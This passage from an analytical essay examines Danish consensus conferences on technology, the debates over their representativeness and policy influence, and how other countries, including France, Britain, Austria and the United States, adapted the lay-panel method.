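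Horst and Irwin treat the active pursuit of consensus, which they call "consensusing", as a political ideal with effects of its own, which in Denmark include a sense of what the nation is. They do not reject consensus. They mention that the Danish Council of Ethics, an expert committee, found it very hard to agree on controversial questions and often reported its disagreements. Lay panels, by contrast, produced agreed texts on gene technology within a day or two. The citizens may have been more flexible, but they also had a deadline and an audience waiting for a single document, which may explain as much of the difference.

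Quieter members may also give way to more confident ones. Scheufele cites a study of a deliberative poll, in which a larger sample of citizens discusses an issue in small groups and then answers a survey. The five most outspoken members of each group made more than half of the comments, and the five quietest made less than 8 percent. Few researchers have analysed conversations in public meetings this way, so it is unclear how far the figures apply to a consensus conference with a trained facilitator.

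Hennen says little about this objection, granting that the need for a presentable result can tempt organizers and moderators to streamline a discussion but treating this as poor management, not as a flaw in the method. Hendriks answers it better. She calls the word "consensus" somewhat misleading, because the Danish idea was to see how close a panel could come to agreement without forcing it. Organizers elsewhere have printed majority and minority statements. At a German conference on genetic diagnostics in 2001, all 11 women on the panel opposed genetic testing of embryos before implantation, while all but one of the men supported it. This division had not appeared in the expert committees or in the wider public debate.

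The German case shows that a lay panel can be useful without agreeing. It also supports Felt and Wynne's objection, since the panel's disagreement was arguably its most informative result. The Danish reports remain open to that objection because readers of a single agreed text could not see what individual members had given up.

### Participation as a way to win acceptance

Governments often become interested in public dialogue when they expect resistance. Horst and Irwin quote Tony Blair, who in 2002 wanted Britain "to be a nation at ease with radical knowledge". They observe that policy documents tend to present public scepticism as an obstacle and dialogue as the way to remove it. Similarly, after the European Commission promised in 2001 to involve citizens more in technology policy, critics argued that it wanted to restore confidence in its institutions while pursuing the same goals as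 before.

Hennen concedes that he expects citizen involvement in the EU to remain subordinate to innovation and economic policy, and thinks the critics were wrong to hope that it would transform either. His main evidence against them is that panels often disappoint the people who want a technology accepted. John Dryzek and colleagues compared seven citizens' juries and conferences on genetically modified food. In all seven, the citizens put more weight on precaution than the representatives of science and industry did. The American forum of 2008 fits this pattern, as participants became more worried about human enhancement after studying it.

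A sponsor therefore can't rely on a panel to endorse a technology, but a government can still use the panel's report selectively. The 2003 panel's "yes, but" conflicted with the government's slogan, yet a minister could have quoted the "yes" and left out the conditions. In 1999 the environment minister cited the panel on genetically modified foods to support a policy he already held. Hennen's rules of good practice protect citizens while they deliberate but give them no control over how politicians later use their report.

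### What about 14 people can represent

The Board wanted its panels to be demographically representative, but also wanted open-minded members interested in debating the subject. Scheufele notes that these criteria are in tension and argues that a small, self-selected group can never show how opinions are distributed in the population.

Simple arithmetic supports his point. Even a random sample of 14 people has a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. If such a panel split evenly, the share of the population holding either view could be anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The chance that the panel includes nobody from a group that makes up 5 percent of the population is 0.95 to the power of 14, or about 49 percent, and for a group that makes up 10 percent it is about 23 percent. Organizers can reduce this risk for traits they select on, such as age, but not for opinions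 they never asked about.

Self-selection adds a bias that a larger panel would not remove. The Boston organizers acknowledged to Guston that they had probably recruited unusually civic-minded people. In a deliberative poll that Scheufele discusses, 300 of the 869 people in the original sample attended, and they were more interested in politics than those who stayed away.

A panel also changes as it learns. In an Austrian case, the citizens decided that they could not really speak for the general public because they now knew much more about the subject. Hennen takes this as proof that they had understood their role, which was to simulate informed public opinion. That is a reasonable aim, but a single conference runs the simulation only once, and another 14 citizens listening to other speakers might have come to a different conclusion.

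A small panel can offer a range of considered reasons. Hendriks notes that people in a mixed group are less likely to reinforce the positions they brought with them. The German panel could reveal a division between women and men that specialists had overlooked, but only a survey could have measured it. Similarly, a member of the Folketing could learn from the 2003 report why citizens wanted a common discount rate after listening to economists argue, but not how many Danes would have agreed.

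## Did the conferences change Danish policy?

A lay panel's report cannot show what the population thinks, but it can still affect what politicians, companies and citizens do. Goodin and Dryzek distinguish eight kinds of influence that a mini-public may have:

1. It makes policy itself, because a law gives it a share in the decision.
2. Decision-makers take up its recommendations.
3. It informs public debate.
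4. It lets politicians or companies find out in advance what the public will accept, which Goodin and Dryzek call market testing.
5. It lends legitimacy to a decision.
6. It gives people the confidence to act politically and builds a constituency for a policy.
7. It helps the public hold officials to account.
8. It resists co-option, in which a government weakens its opponents by drawing them into its own process.

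The first kind never arose in Denmark because the panels only gave advice. The eighth follows largely from the size of a panel, because a dozen or so citizens might give way to a government's wishes while organizations outside the panel can still oppose it. The other six could all occur in Denmark, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Goodin and Dryzek deliberately looked for successes because they thought policy researchers took too much delight in exposing failure. They acknowledge that they did not test why some mini-publics have an impact and others don't. Their examples show that influence is possible but give little idea of how common it is.

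### Three decisions credited to the panels

Accounts of the Danish panels tend to cite the same three policy changes. Goodin and Dryzek quote a passage that credits the conferences of the late 1980s with limits on genetic screening in hiring and insurance, the exclusion of genetically modified animals from the government's first biotechnology research programme, and a ban on irradiating any food except dry spices. Sclove, who had helped organize the Boston panel, gives the same examples in nearly the same words in the Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* (2010), so the two texts amount to one piece of evidence. Goodin and Dryzek also warn that nobody can prove a conference was decisive, since the government might have chosen the same policy anyway.

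The likely occasions are the Board's 1987 conference on gene technology in industry and agriculture and two from 1989, on mapping the human genome and on food irradiation. The Co-Intelligence Institute's website lists all three.

### Modified animals and the research programme

The strongest evidence that a conference changed a decision comes from 1987, when the panel made a specific recommendation and parliament soon adopted it. According to Levidow's *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries* (2007), the Board timed the conference to coincide with a parliamentary debate on gene technology. The panel's report dealt with ethics as well as risk. The Folketing then accepted one of the panel's key recommendations and voted to exclude animals from the national research programme for 1987–90.

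Besides the panel, environmental groups also put pressure on the Folketing. They had started the Danish debate on agricultural biotechnology in the mid-1980s. NOAH, the Danish affiliate of Friends of the Earth, published a series of booklets that called for a law on releasing genetically modified organisms. In 1986 a "green" majority in the Folketing wrote a ban into the Gene Technology Act on releases unless enough was known about their ecological consequences. In practice this stopped releases for several years. The Folketing also set aside money for NOAH and some trade unions to stimulate debate, and NOAH used it to hold ten public conferences on subjects including animal welfare and ethics.

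So a majority was already prepared to restrict gene technology, and it might have excluded animals without a panel's advice. But the Act of 1986 dealt with releases into the environment, not with which research the state should fund. On funding, the panel could have tipped the decision, or at least given the majority a good argument. Levidow relied mainly on other people's accounts of the conference, including one by a member of the Board's staff, so his version is not fully independent of the organizers.

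The decision was also narrow. It withheld funding from one kind of research for the duration of one programme, but did not ban anyone from modifying animals.

### Genetic tests in hiring and insurance

Limits on genetic testing took much longer. The history below comes from the report of Gentestudvalget, an official committee on genetic tests, and from the parliamentary papers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
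| 1989 | The Board holds its conference on mapping the human genome. |
| 1989–90 session | The Folketing receives a first motion against genetic tests in hiring and insurance. |
| 16 January 1991 | The Socialist People's Party tables much the same motion again, as B 8. |
| 25 April 1991 | The Folketing adopts B 8, which instructs the government to propose a ban. |
| 22 April 1992 | The government introduces a bill, but the summer recess comes before the Folketing can finish it. |
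| 8 October 1992 | The labour minister reintroduces the bill. |
| 12 February 1993 | After a change of government, the Socialist People's Party tables a broader bill of its own. |
| 24 May 1993 | The Folketing's labour market committee holds a hearing on both bills. |
| 9 September 1993 | The labour market committee reports that there is little point in banning a single method of testing. |
| 26 April 1995 | The labour minister introduces a bill on health information in the labour market. |
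| 24 April 1996 | Act No. 286 limits employers' use of health information. |
| 10 June 1997 | Act No. 413 limits its use by insurers and pension funds. |

The start of this history fits the claim made for the panel. *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test* (Folketinget, 1991) records that B 8 largely repeated a motion from the 1989–90 session. That motion came close enough to the genome conference that the panel could have prompted it, though the panel and the party may simply have shared a concern that was widespread at the time.

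The labour minister quoted the party's reasons in Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om forbud mod anvendelse af genetiske tests ved ansættelser* (1992). The party said that many companies in the United States, Germany and elsewhere had begun to demand DNA analyses of job applicants, to reject people who would cope badly with the working environment. It objected that these companies were selecting people who could survive bad conditions instead of improving the conditions. It wanted the Folketing to act before the practice became a problem in Denmark. The minister traced the bill to B 8 and did not mention the conference. This omission is only weak evidence against the panel's influence, because ministers use the notes to a bill to explain its purpose and legal effects and don't need to list everyone who influenced the idea.

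The Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Christian People's Party passed B 8, but the matter remained contested. In the committee report printed in Folketinget, a minority argued that too little was known about the uses of genetic tests to justify a ban yet. The Progress Party's member thought a ban would drive the tests underground. The Social Liberals had campaigned for a technology board, but their member recommended rejecting B 8, so the panel had not persuaded even them, however clearly it may have spoken on the point.

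More objections followed when the government asked organizations for their views. The insurers' association called the ban unnecessary, and the industry reported that no Danish company used DNA analyses or planned to. The union confederation LO saw a need for a law but feared that this one would clash with workplace safety rules, and wanted it to apply only to hiring. The Working Environment Council refused to support the bill because it feared that people already employed would lose the protection against illness and accidents that medical progress might offer them.

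At the hearing in 1993, participants broadly agreed that information from a genetic test is hard to separate from other information about a person's health. This undermined the original idea of banning the test itself. Gentestudvalget then met 15 times, and the employers' representatives dissented from its conclusions. Folketinget's bill, *Forslag til lov om brug af helbredsoplysninger m.v. på arbejdsmarkedet* (1995), dropped the ban on a single method. Under its purpose clause, employers must not unjustifiably use health information to limit a person's chances of getting or keeping a job, whether the information comes from a genetic examination, an ordinary one or some other source.

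The first of the two laws came seven years after the conference and the second eight. The panel may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but unions, employers, doctors and officials played a far more visible part in shaping what the Folketing passed. Those who credit the panel with "legislation" may be thinking of the 1991 resolution, which bound the government to propose a law but did not restrict any employer or insurer.

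### Food irradiation

Food irradiation exposes food to ionizing radiation, usually to kill microbes or make the food keep longer. After the 1989 conference, the Folketing adopted a policy against irradiation, except for dry spices, and Denmark kept to that policy.

What changed is less clear. In a committee report from the 1989–90 session, printed in Folketinget, the Socialist People's Party mentioned irradiation as a treatment that Denmark did not then permit. The party objected to a bill meant to fulfil Denmark's obligations under European Community law because it feared the bill would approve such treatments indirectly. It wanted the Folketing itself to vote on any such change.

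If Denmark had prohibited irradiation before the panel met, the panel helped to defend an existing rule against pressure from Europe. That would be real influence, but easier to achieve, since no Danish producer would have had to give anything up. If the prohibition came afterwards, the panel has a stronger claim to have influenced policy. Goodin and Dryzek seem to favour the second reading. Their conclusion lists Danish policy on irradiated food among the cases where direct influence "can be observed", although they warn earlier that nobody can prove such influence. They offer no evidence for this beyond the passage they quote.

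### Did parliament use the reports?

The sociologist Anthony Giddens made a much broader claim in 2007. He wrote that the findings of Danish conferences enter parliamentary discussion "as a matter of routine" and that they "have directly influenced parliamentary decisions". Horst and Irwin quote him as an example of the praise Denmark received from abroad, but they found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone directly into public policy.

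Their finding allows for an exception or two, possibly including the 1987 vote, but it is hard to reconcile with routine influence on decisions. Giddens's other claim, about discussion, does have an example, since the environment minister cited the panel on modified foods in the 1999 debate. But he cited it to support a policy he already had, and a single example does not show that the conferences routinely influenced discussion.

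Members of the Folketing were at least aware of the reports and seem to have liked them. The main study of their views is Joss's *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (1998), which used a postal survey of members, in-depth interviews with some of them, and a representative poll of how many Danes knew about the conferences. According to the Wilson Center report, the members Joss interviewed generally appreciated the procedure, and several eagerly took down conference reports from their office shelves.

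Politicians don't keep most reports, so one that they keep has had some success. But members of parliament had little reason to criticize ordinary citizens who had given up their weekends, and those interested in technology were probably the most willing to answer. Their approval of the procedure doesn't establish an effect on policy. For that, a researcher would need to know which member changed a vote, a question or an amendment after reading a report.

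Joss draws a more modest conclusion than Giddens. He argues that participation should help elected institutions assess technology, not replace their assessment. He also thinks it is more likely to be effective where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. The events of 1987 fit this well, since NOAH and the unions were already campaigning on gene technology when the panel reported, and they continued afterwards.

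### Public awareness and legitimacy

By 1995 about 35 percent of Danes were familiar with consensus conferences, according to surveys cited in the Wilson Center report. That is a high figure for an advisory procedure that involved one or two small panels a year, but people who had heard of the conferences did not necessarily know what any panel had concluded.

The local debates reached people more directly. Levidow reports that the Board and the Danish Adult Education Association supported more than 500 local meetings on biotechnology between 1987 and 1990. Environmental groups often supplied the speakers. Trade unions ran another programme with government money and asked participants whether modified crops would ease or worsen the problems of growing a single crop over large areas.

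Levidow argues that the first conference had its deepest effect through this wider debate. The Folketing's environment committee scrutinized how officials assessed modified crops, often using questions that environmental groups had supplied. Danish regulators therefore had to consider how the crops would affect herbicide use and farming as a whole. They then proposed that European risk assessments cover the same effects, at a time when the dominant member states assumed that herbicide-tolerant crops would benefit the environment.

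This influence was on how officials applied the law, so a search for changed statutes would miss it. It also resembles what Goodin and Dryzek mean by popular oversight. But the environmental groups had their own funds, meetings and contacts in the Folketing, so most of these events could have happened without the lay panel. Levidow shows that participation in a broad sense made Danish regulators more accountable, but his case that the conference was a separate cause is weaker.

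He also concludes, from Danish and other European examples, that such exercises helped hold governments accountable for their regulatory criteria but not for their choices about innovation. The Danish vote of 1987 fits this conclusion poorly, because the Folketing was choosing which innovation to fund when it excluded animals from the research programme, regardless of who persuaded it.

Public debate may also have affected the legitimacy of Danish policy. The Wilson Center report cites a 1991 European Commission study which found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their country's biotechnology policies. Sclove connects this with the conferences and the hundreds of local debates. That explanation is plausible, but Denmark also had unusually strict rules on releasing genetically modified organisms, and Danes may have supported the policy because they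 agreed with those rules. A comparison between countries at one time cannot separate the effect of the debates from that of the rules.

Greater support would not show that citizens had influenced anything, either, since winning acceptance is just what critics suspect governments of wanting from participation.

### Novo Nordisk and the 1992 panel on animals

Some of the clearest claims of influence concern a company. In November 1992 the Board held a conference on "technological animals", meaning animals altered by gene technology. The panel's report took no side on the technology in general. The panel feared that patents would encourage people to treat animals purely as objects, and that this could lead to treating human beings the same way. It also worried that modified animals released into the wild might displace other species or pass on unwanted traits. But it saw no appreciable ecological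 danger in keeping modified cows in a fenced field, and it supported freezing sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity.

The panel deplored designing animals to withstand the rigours of existing industrial farming but endorsed genetic engineering that could help treat incurable diseases. According to the Wilson Center report and to Goodin and Dryzek, the Danish biotechnology company Novo Nordisk then re-evaluated its research and development strategy. Goodin and Dryzek add that the company wanted to focus on work more likely to win public approval, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe human illnesses.

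Goodin and Dryzek treat this as market testing. A company that learns early what people object to can avoid the cost of developing it. Representatives of the Danish Council of Industry agreed that product developers had benefited from working in a more critical environment, where they could foresee some negative reactions and improve their products.

If this happened as described, it would be an important kind of influence, because the panel would have changed a company's plans without going through parliament. But the two accounts again share much of their wording, and neither identifies a project that Novo Nordisk abandoned. The company was already a major producer of insulin, and medicines were an obvious direction for it. The panel may have changed the company's strategy or given it a welcome reason to follow one that suited it.

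Writing about the same panel, Lars Klüver, who worked at the Board, argues in *Consensus conferences and technological animals* (1998) that lay people do as fine a job as an ethicist could and also have a "large political credibility" that no single academic can have. Industry's reaction gives this some support, since a company has commercial reasons to care about what ordinary people find repugnant. There is less support for it in how politicians responded, since they could admire a panel and still do what they had planned.

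### When does a panel get a hearing?

EUROPTA, a European research project, compared 16 participatory procedures to find out why some attracted more attention than others. Hennen reports that two factors were decisive.

Whether a procedure was heard depended partly on the state of the public debate. It had little chance if the debate was well advanced, interest groups had taken firm positions and a political decision was imminent. It did better where people were still looking for ideas and for ways to describe the problem, which at the end of the 1990s was true above all of sustainable development.

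The response also depended on the organizer's position. Procedures that academic institutions started on their own, with no link to the decision, drew little response. Procedures run by a body with a defined advisory role, for instance to a parliament, drew more, provided that public involvement was part of the political culture and politicians felt some commitment to the procedure. Hennen gives the Dutch Rathenau Institute as an example, and the Board as an even better one.

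The 1999 conference on modified foods roughly fits the first condition. The government had decided on its moratorium before the panel met, and the panel's report had no obvious effect. The 1987 conference is harder to explain, because it took place while the Folketing was already considering the issue and after campaigners had made their views known. Perhaps the parties had firm positions on releasing modified organisms but not yet on research with animals. If so, the condition applies to the specific question a panel answers, and a heated debate about a technology may still include questions that nobody has settled.

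Politicians pay most attention to a subject when they are about to decide on it, but by then they are least open to persuasion. If a panel reports earlier, politicians are more open to persuasion, but fewer of them read the report. The Board needed many months to prepare a conference, so it could hardly time one for the short period when politicians were both interested and undecided.

The second condition also seems insufficient alone. The Board kept its statutory role throughout the 2000s, but politicians' commitment weakened, and Horst and Irwin report that the Board felt its work was getting less attention in policy-making and public debate. EUROPTA covered 16 cases, most of them from countries with different institutions and traditions, so it could not easily separate the effect of an advisory role from that of a political culture in which people expected such advice.

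EUROPTA's findings also concern visibility and resonance, meaning whether anyone noticed a procedure and picked up its results. Hennen thinks this is the right standard, although it is lower than requiring a changed decision.

### Is expert advice any more effective?

Hennen concedes that the direct influence of participatory procedures on political decisions is "usually minimal and hardly apparent". He argues that independent expert advice has no more influence, so it would be unfair to expect more of citizens than of scientists. Members of parliament hear from party colleagues, lobbyists, officials and scientists, and nobody can trace the effect of a single report. Most scientific advice becomes, at best, background knowledge in the mind of an individual member. Independent assessment is at a particular disadvantage because it is not written to serve anyone's immediate interests and tends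 to make a decision look more complicated.

Danish politicians evidently ignored other advisers as well as lay panels. Horst and Irwin report that policy-makers most commonly disregarded the recommendations of the Danish Council of Ethics, even when its expert members agreed.

Expert assessment has sometimes had measurable effects. According to the Wilson Center report, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment documented one study that helped the government save more than $500 million and another that helped save about $85 million. A typical study cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million. The office reported these successes itself, and most of its studies presumably produced no measurable savings. Even so, the two cases show that it is reasonable to look for visible effects.

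Sclove also compares Europe with the United States, which closed its technology assessment office in 1995 while assessment flourished in Europe. He regards this as something like a natural experiment, and gives assessment part of the credit for Europe's later moves to regulate chemicals in groups, prepare for climate change and treat genetically modified foods more cautiously. The comparison is weak evidence, because Europe and the United States differed in many other ways. Levidow, for example, describes how food scandals such as mad cow disease undermined Europeans' trust in official assurances about genetically modified crops.

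Hennen warns convincingly against judging the Board by the number of laws it changed, but this argument is weaker as a justification for the consensus conference in particular. The Board could arrange an expert hearing far more quickly than a conference. If both had equally little visible effect on policy, the hearing was the better choice for a member of parliament who only wanted information.

The case for the conference must then rest on what experts cannot supply, such as a considered lay view of which purposes justify a technology. The 1992 panel provided such a view. But citizens also take part in the hope that someone will listen, so they have far more reason than experts to feel aggrieved if their report is ignored. Goodin and Dryzek note that the public can become sceptical when it doubts that politicians will take any notice of a panel.

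## What happened when others used the method?

Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, counted at least 19 consensus conferences outside Denmark by the end of 1999, starting with a Dutch one in 1993 on genetically modified animals. Seifert (2006), in *Local steps in an international career*, extended the list to 2005, when it reached 33 conferences in 15 countries. The conveners included a parliamentary office, a science museum and a public relations agency. Most of the conferences followed the Danish procedure fairly closely, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a panel's effect depends on who convened it.

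Few countries used the method regularly. National TA institutions held conferences repeatedly in the Netherlands, Switzerland and Norway, which account for 12 of the 33. According to the encyclopedia entry *Consensus Conferences*, no other country adopted the method as thoroughly as Denmark.

Foreign conveners also used the method for a narrower range of subjects. By Seifert's count, 58 percent of the conferences abroad dealt with biotechnology, compared with about 22 percent in Denmark. Marris and Joly point out that the Danish panel discussed gene technology in 1987, when the technology was young and many choices were still open. Modified crops reached the world market on a large scale in 1996, and most foreign panels on modified food met after that, when companies had already made the main technical and commercial decisions. Marris and Joly conclude that public institutions turned to lay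 panels to get out of conflicts they could not settle in the usual way. That is harder than what the Board had in mind, at least if EUROPTA was right that panels receive little attention once interest groups have taken firm positions.

### Three uses of a panel on modified food

In *Deliberative innovation to different effect*, Dryzek and Tucker (2008) compared consensus conferences on genetically modified food in Denmark, France and the United States. They examined how each conference came about, whether people saw it as legitimate, and what effect it had on policy and public debate.

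They relate the differences to each country's political system. Denmark is "actively inclusive", meaning the state draws citizens and organized groups into policymaking. France is "exclusive" and gives few outsiders access. The United States is "passively inclusive", where groups are free to organize and lobby but the state leaves the initiative to them.

Denmark, France and the United States use lay panels differently. In Denmark the use is integrative, because the panel is a normal part of how parliament and the public deal with a new technology. In France it is managerial, because the authorities set up a panel to handle a problem of their own and keep control of what follows. In the United States it is advocacy, because people outside government convene the panel and then have to compete with everyone else who wants something from policymakers to promote its conclusions.

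An integrative use does not guarantee much influence, since the Danish panel of 1999 had only a modest immediate effect. The comparison also has only one country for each type of political system, so it cannot separate the effect of the system from that of the convener or the timing. In a talk summarized in the PATH Conference's *Proceedings of Conference* (2006), Dryzek drew on the comparison to argue that mini-publics need supportive structures in government and the wider public sphere, and that the right structures vary with the political system.

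### The French citizens' conference of 1998

The French conference grew out of a dispute over Bt176, a maize modified to resist insects and a herbicide. In 1994 the company Ciba-Geigy, later part of Novartis, applied through France to market it, and the French authorities supported the application. When the EU's environment ministers voted in June 1996, France was the only country in favour, with 13 against and one abstaining, but the European Commission still authorized the maize that December. In February 1997 the French government unexpectedly allowed its sale but banned its cultivation in France. The chair of the expert committee that had supported the application resigned the next day.

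A left-green government took office later that year. In November 1997 it announced that farmers could grow Bt176 after all, and in the same press release promised a public debate on the Danish model. Several environmental, farming and consumer groups called this a fait accompli. According to Marris and Joly, the conference gave the government a legitimate reason to delay other decisions while the United States and the European Commission pressed it to admit more modified crops. Because the government had promised to finish before July 1998, the organizers had about six months, half the time the Board considered necessary. The conference took place in June, during the football World Cup in France, when, as Goodin and Dryzek note, the media's attention was elsewhere.

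The government asked OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing scientific and technological choices, to organize the conference. OPECST had 16 members from each house and normally worked by hearing experts. A few months earlier it had rejected a proposal for a consensus conference, which its members saw as a step towards direct democracy. This time it agreed, on condition that the government stayed out of the process. Marris and Joly observe that this independence suited both sides but weakened the connection between the conference and any decision. The government never said what it would do with the panel's recommendations.

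Jean-Yves Le Déaut, OPECST's president and a Socialist member of parliament, was already conducting an inquiry into modified crops, for which he heard more than 200 people. The conference was added to that inquiry. The steering committee used his hearings to decide which themes the panel's teachers should cover, and drew the list of possible speakers from the people he had heard.

The committee consisted of seven academics, four of whom were already Le Déaut's advisers. It was so worried about manipulation that it changed the Danish procedure. It included no stakeholders, held no hearing of interested parties, and had a marketing agency recruit the panel instead of advertising for volunteers, because it feared that pressure groups would plant people among them. Le Déaut at first planned to keep the names of the committee and the teachers secret. Environmental groups concluded that the organizers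 were deliberately excluding them, and several important ones refused to take part.

Both the organizers and their critics underestimated the panel. The 15 citizens interrupted their teachers and the experts and brought them back to the points they cared about. One newspaper reported that they had been discourteous to specialists. After questioning 27 experts, they spent 20 hours, through the night, writing their report, which they presented on 22 June. Many observers summarized it as "yes, but". The panel did not oppose modified crops in principle, but asked for:

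- clear and reliable labelling, with modified and ordinary products kept apart throughout the food chain;
- representatives of society in the regulatory system;
- new laws on liability for harm discovered later;
- more public research, particularly on ecological risks;
- an end to the use of antibiotic resistance genes as markers in modified plants.

Some panel members also thought a moratorium was advisable until these conditions were met. Opponents of modified crops often cited this support for a moratorium but left out the conditions.

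Le Déaut submitted his own report to OPECST eight days later. He supported most of the panel's recommendations, included its text as an annex and explained where he disagreed. He wanted to ban only some of the antibiotic resistance genes. The panel had proposed two sub-committees, one of them for citizens, within the expert commission that evaluated modified organisms, but Le Déaut wanted any citizens' commission to be clearly separate from the experts. Levidow objects that he presumed to speak for the panel and protected the image of scientific advice as neutral.

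On 30 July the government approved two more lines of modified maize and announced a two-year moratorium on plants such as oilseed rape that could cross with other species. It promised labelling and a national system for tracing modified plants. It decided, against the panel's advice, to judge antibiotic resistance genes case by case. It never replied directly to the panel's report.

Most of this matched what the government had announced in November, before anyone had chosen the citizens. Senior civil servants told Marris and Joly that the panel had supported the government's position. Marris and Joly accept that the conference gave added legitimacy to new policies that some people within government had opposed. They also think it had an effect before it took place, because food retailers, research institutes and campaigners had to work out their positions in the months beforehand. In June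 1999 France helped to secure a suspension of new approvals in the EU, citing inadequate labelling and traceability rules among its reasons. That was consistent with the panel's wishes, but also with the government's earlier policy. In France, the tracing system still existed only as feasibility studies in 1999, and focus groups showed that ordinary people were essentially unaware of the conference.

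"Managerial" therefore seems a fair description. The government chose the timing, a parliamentarian interpreted the result, and the panel strengthened a policy it had not made. But the citizens were not managed very successfully. Marris and Joly believe the experts and politicians learned more from the process than the panel did.

### Choosing a quiet subject

France held its conference during a controversy, while organizers in Britain, Switzerland and Austria preferred to test the method on a less controversial topic.

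The British conference took place at Regent's College in London in November 1994. Staff at the Science Museum proposed and ran it, and a public research council for biotechnology paid for it. Levidow reports that the council hesitated until it settled on plant biotechnology as the least contentious part of the field. Civil servants criticized the choice because nobody in government was debating the subject at the time. An Open University course unit, also called *Consensus Conferences*, describes a lay panel of 16 people, including a pilot, a road sweeper, a retired engineer and a student taking A-levels.

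The panel wanted compulsory labelling of modified food and opposed any extension of patent rights. It called British regulation among the most stringent but saw room for improvement. The organizers told its members to write a single report without minority views, and Levidow thinks this buried their worries about who would control the technology. But after campaign groups accused the organizers of belonging to the biotechnology lobby, the panel sent the steering committee's representatives and even its own facilitator out of the room while it wrote.

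Afterwards the organizers announced that the panel had given plant biotechnology "qualified support", while a campaign group reprinted extracts under the title "Whose consensus?". Neither reading mattered much in Parliament, because it had no decision to make on the subject. But environment ministry officials welcomed the report as a defence against industry and other ministries, which wanted looser rules.

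In Switzerland, the national TA centre also avoided genetically modified crops at first because it considered them too sensitive. Its first conference, a "PubliForum" in May 1998, dealt with electricity and society. Mirenowicz (2001), in *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, judged it a success and compared it with the French conference held a month later. He concluded that how democratic a conference is depends heavily on the organizers' initial framing of the issue. The two countries' democratic traditions also differed, so framing cannot be the whole explanation. The Swiss centre took up genetically modified food the following year, which suggests that a permanent institution can reasonably start with an easier subject to gain experience.

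The Austrian organizers had no such plans for a second attempt. The Austrian Council, which advised the government on research and technology, was running a publicity campaign of 40 projects to make science more popular. Communication Matters, one of the public relations agencies involved, suggested a consensus conference, partly because it hoped to sell the technique later. Seifert found that the agency cared little about the subject. It rejected nuclear energy, traffic and stem cells as too controversial and chose genetic data, a topic with no ongoing public debate or pending decision. An expert from Austria's main TA institute at first refused to help, because the institute did not think a participatory exercise belonged in an image campaign.

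In other respects the agency followed the Danish procedure carefully. It invited 4,000 randomly selected people, received 105 applications and chose 12 citizens. They met for two preparatory workshops and a long weekend in June 2003. Their recommendations included psychological counselling for patients facing a grave diagnosis, strict data protection, caution about mass screening and a lower age limit for voluntary genetic tests. A delegation presented these to the chairman of parliament, who promised to pass them on, but parliament never discussed them. The media took almost no interest, apart from the public broadcaster, which was involved in the campaign. Seifert found only five articles in three daily newspapers.

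He suspects that the uncontroversial subject made it easier for the citizens to agree but made the result irrelevant. By contrast, Austrian protesters against genetically modified food organized the second-largest popular initiative in the country's history in the 1990s and forced the government to adopt very strict rules, without a lay panel.

### Conveners outside government

Groups outside government convened the Australian and Canadian conferences of March 1999, and no parliament was waiting for the panels' reports. In Australia, a consumers' association took the initiative, and 14 citizens met in Canberra. In Canada, a team at the University of Calgary brought together a panel of 15.

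The Australian conference nevertheless did fairly well. According to Goodin and Dryzek, there had been little public debate on the subject before. The conference received substantial media coverage, and members of parliament cited it in later debates. The panel recommended caution but no ban or moratorium. Monsanto, the main company promoting the technology, sent a representative who treated the event as a public relations exercise and talked down to the citizens. They reacted with hostility, and he was so chastened that he moved from his reserved seat to the balcony when they presented their report. The company then changed its communications strategy, which was a real effect, though an easier change than altering the product.

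Einsiedel and colleagues concluded from these two conferences and the Danish one that the model "travels well". Einsiedel worked at the university that ran the Canadian conference, so this is not entirely an outsider's verdict. It is convincing as far as the procedure goes. Citizens in all these countries studied difficult material, questioned experts and wrote sensible reports, even in Austria, where they were ignored.

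Universities and non-profit groups have organized most of the panels in the United States. There have been about fifteen, according to the encyclopedia entry, all held as part of research. But Congress gave the method some official standing in a 2003 law on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. The law requires the responsible agency to ensure that ethical, legal and environmental concerns are considered, and it names consensus conferences as one way to do so.

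That law led to a 2008 forum on human enhancement, held at six sites. *Replicating participatory devices* (Laurent, 2009) describes how it was prepared. The National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University, and Patrick Hamlett, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, coordinated the forum. Hamlett wanted to study how powerful speakers dominate a discussion and how organizers can prevent it. At a planning meeting in March 2007, he told his colleagues that "we will get publications out of it". The organizers chose human enhancement because it seemed a good subject for deliberation, and they added future scenarios to the briefing material to give citizens something definite to discuss. Recruitment was difficult, and at one site an organizer walked all over the city handing out flyers.

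The forum existed mainly to produce knowledge about deliberation, so it was neither advocacy nor management in Dryzek and Tucker's sense. Its purpose did not depend much on whether Congress read the citizens' recommendations. A law that mentioned consensus conferences had led to the forum, but no official needed its conclusions.

### World Wide Views

In 2009 the Board itself ran *World Wide Views on Global Warming*, which put the same questions to citizens in 38 countries on the same day, a little over two months before the UN climate summit in Copenhagen. National partners recruited groups of about 100 people, chosen to reflect the local population. The participants read the same booklet, watched the same films, discussed each theme at small tables with a moderator and then voted.

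Unlike in a consensus conference, the organizers wrote the questions and the possible answers, and the citizens did not question any experts. The format let the Board compare results between countries and summarize them in percentages. The Board's successor, the Foundation, ran two more rounds.

| Date | Subject | Countries | Citizens | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 September 2009 | Global warming | 38 | About 4,000 | About nine in ten thought a deal in Copenhagen urgent, and a similar share wanted to limit warming to 2°C or less. |
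| 15 September 2012 | Biodiversity | 25 | About 3,000 | Large majorities wanted stronger protection of nature. |
| 6 June 2015 | Climate and energy | 76 | About 10,000 | About two-thirds saw climate measures mainly as a chance to improve their quality of life. |

The Copenhagen summit ended without the binding treaty most participants had wanted. The 2009 results hardly reached policymakers in the United States, where citizens had met at five sites. Delborne, Schneider and colleagues (2013), some of whom had helped run the American meetings, examined why in *Policy pathways, policy networks, and citizen deliberation*. They stress that the organizers, many of whom worked at universities, had weak ties to the networks of people who make climate policy. The organizers had no established route for getting the results to policymakers.

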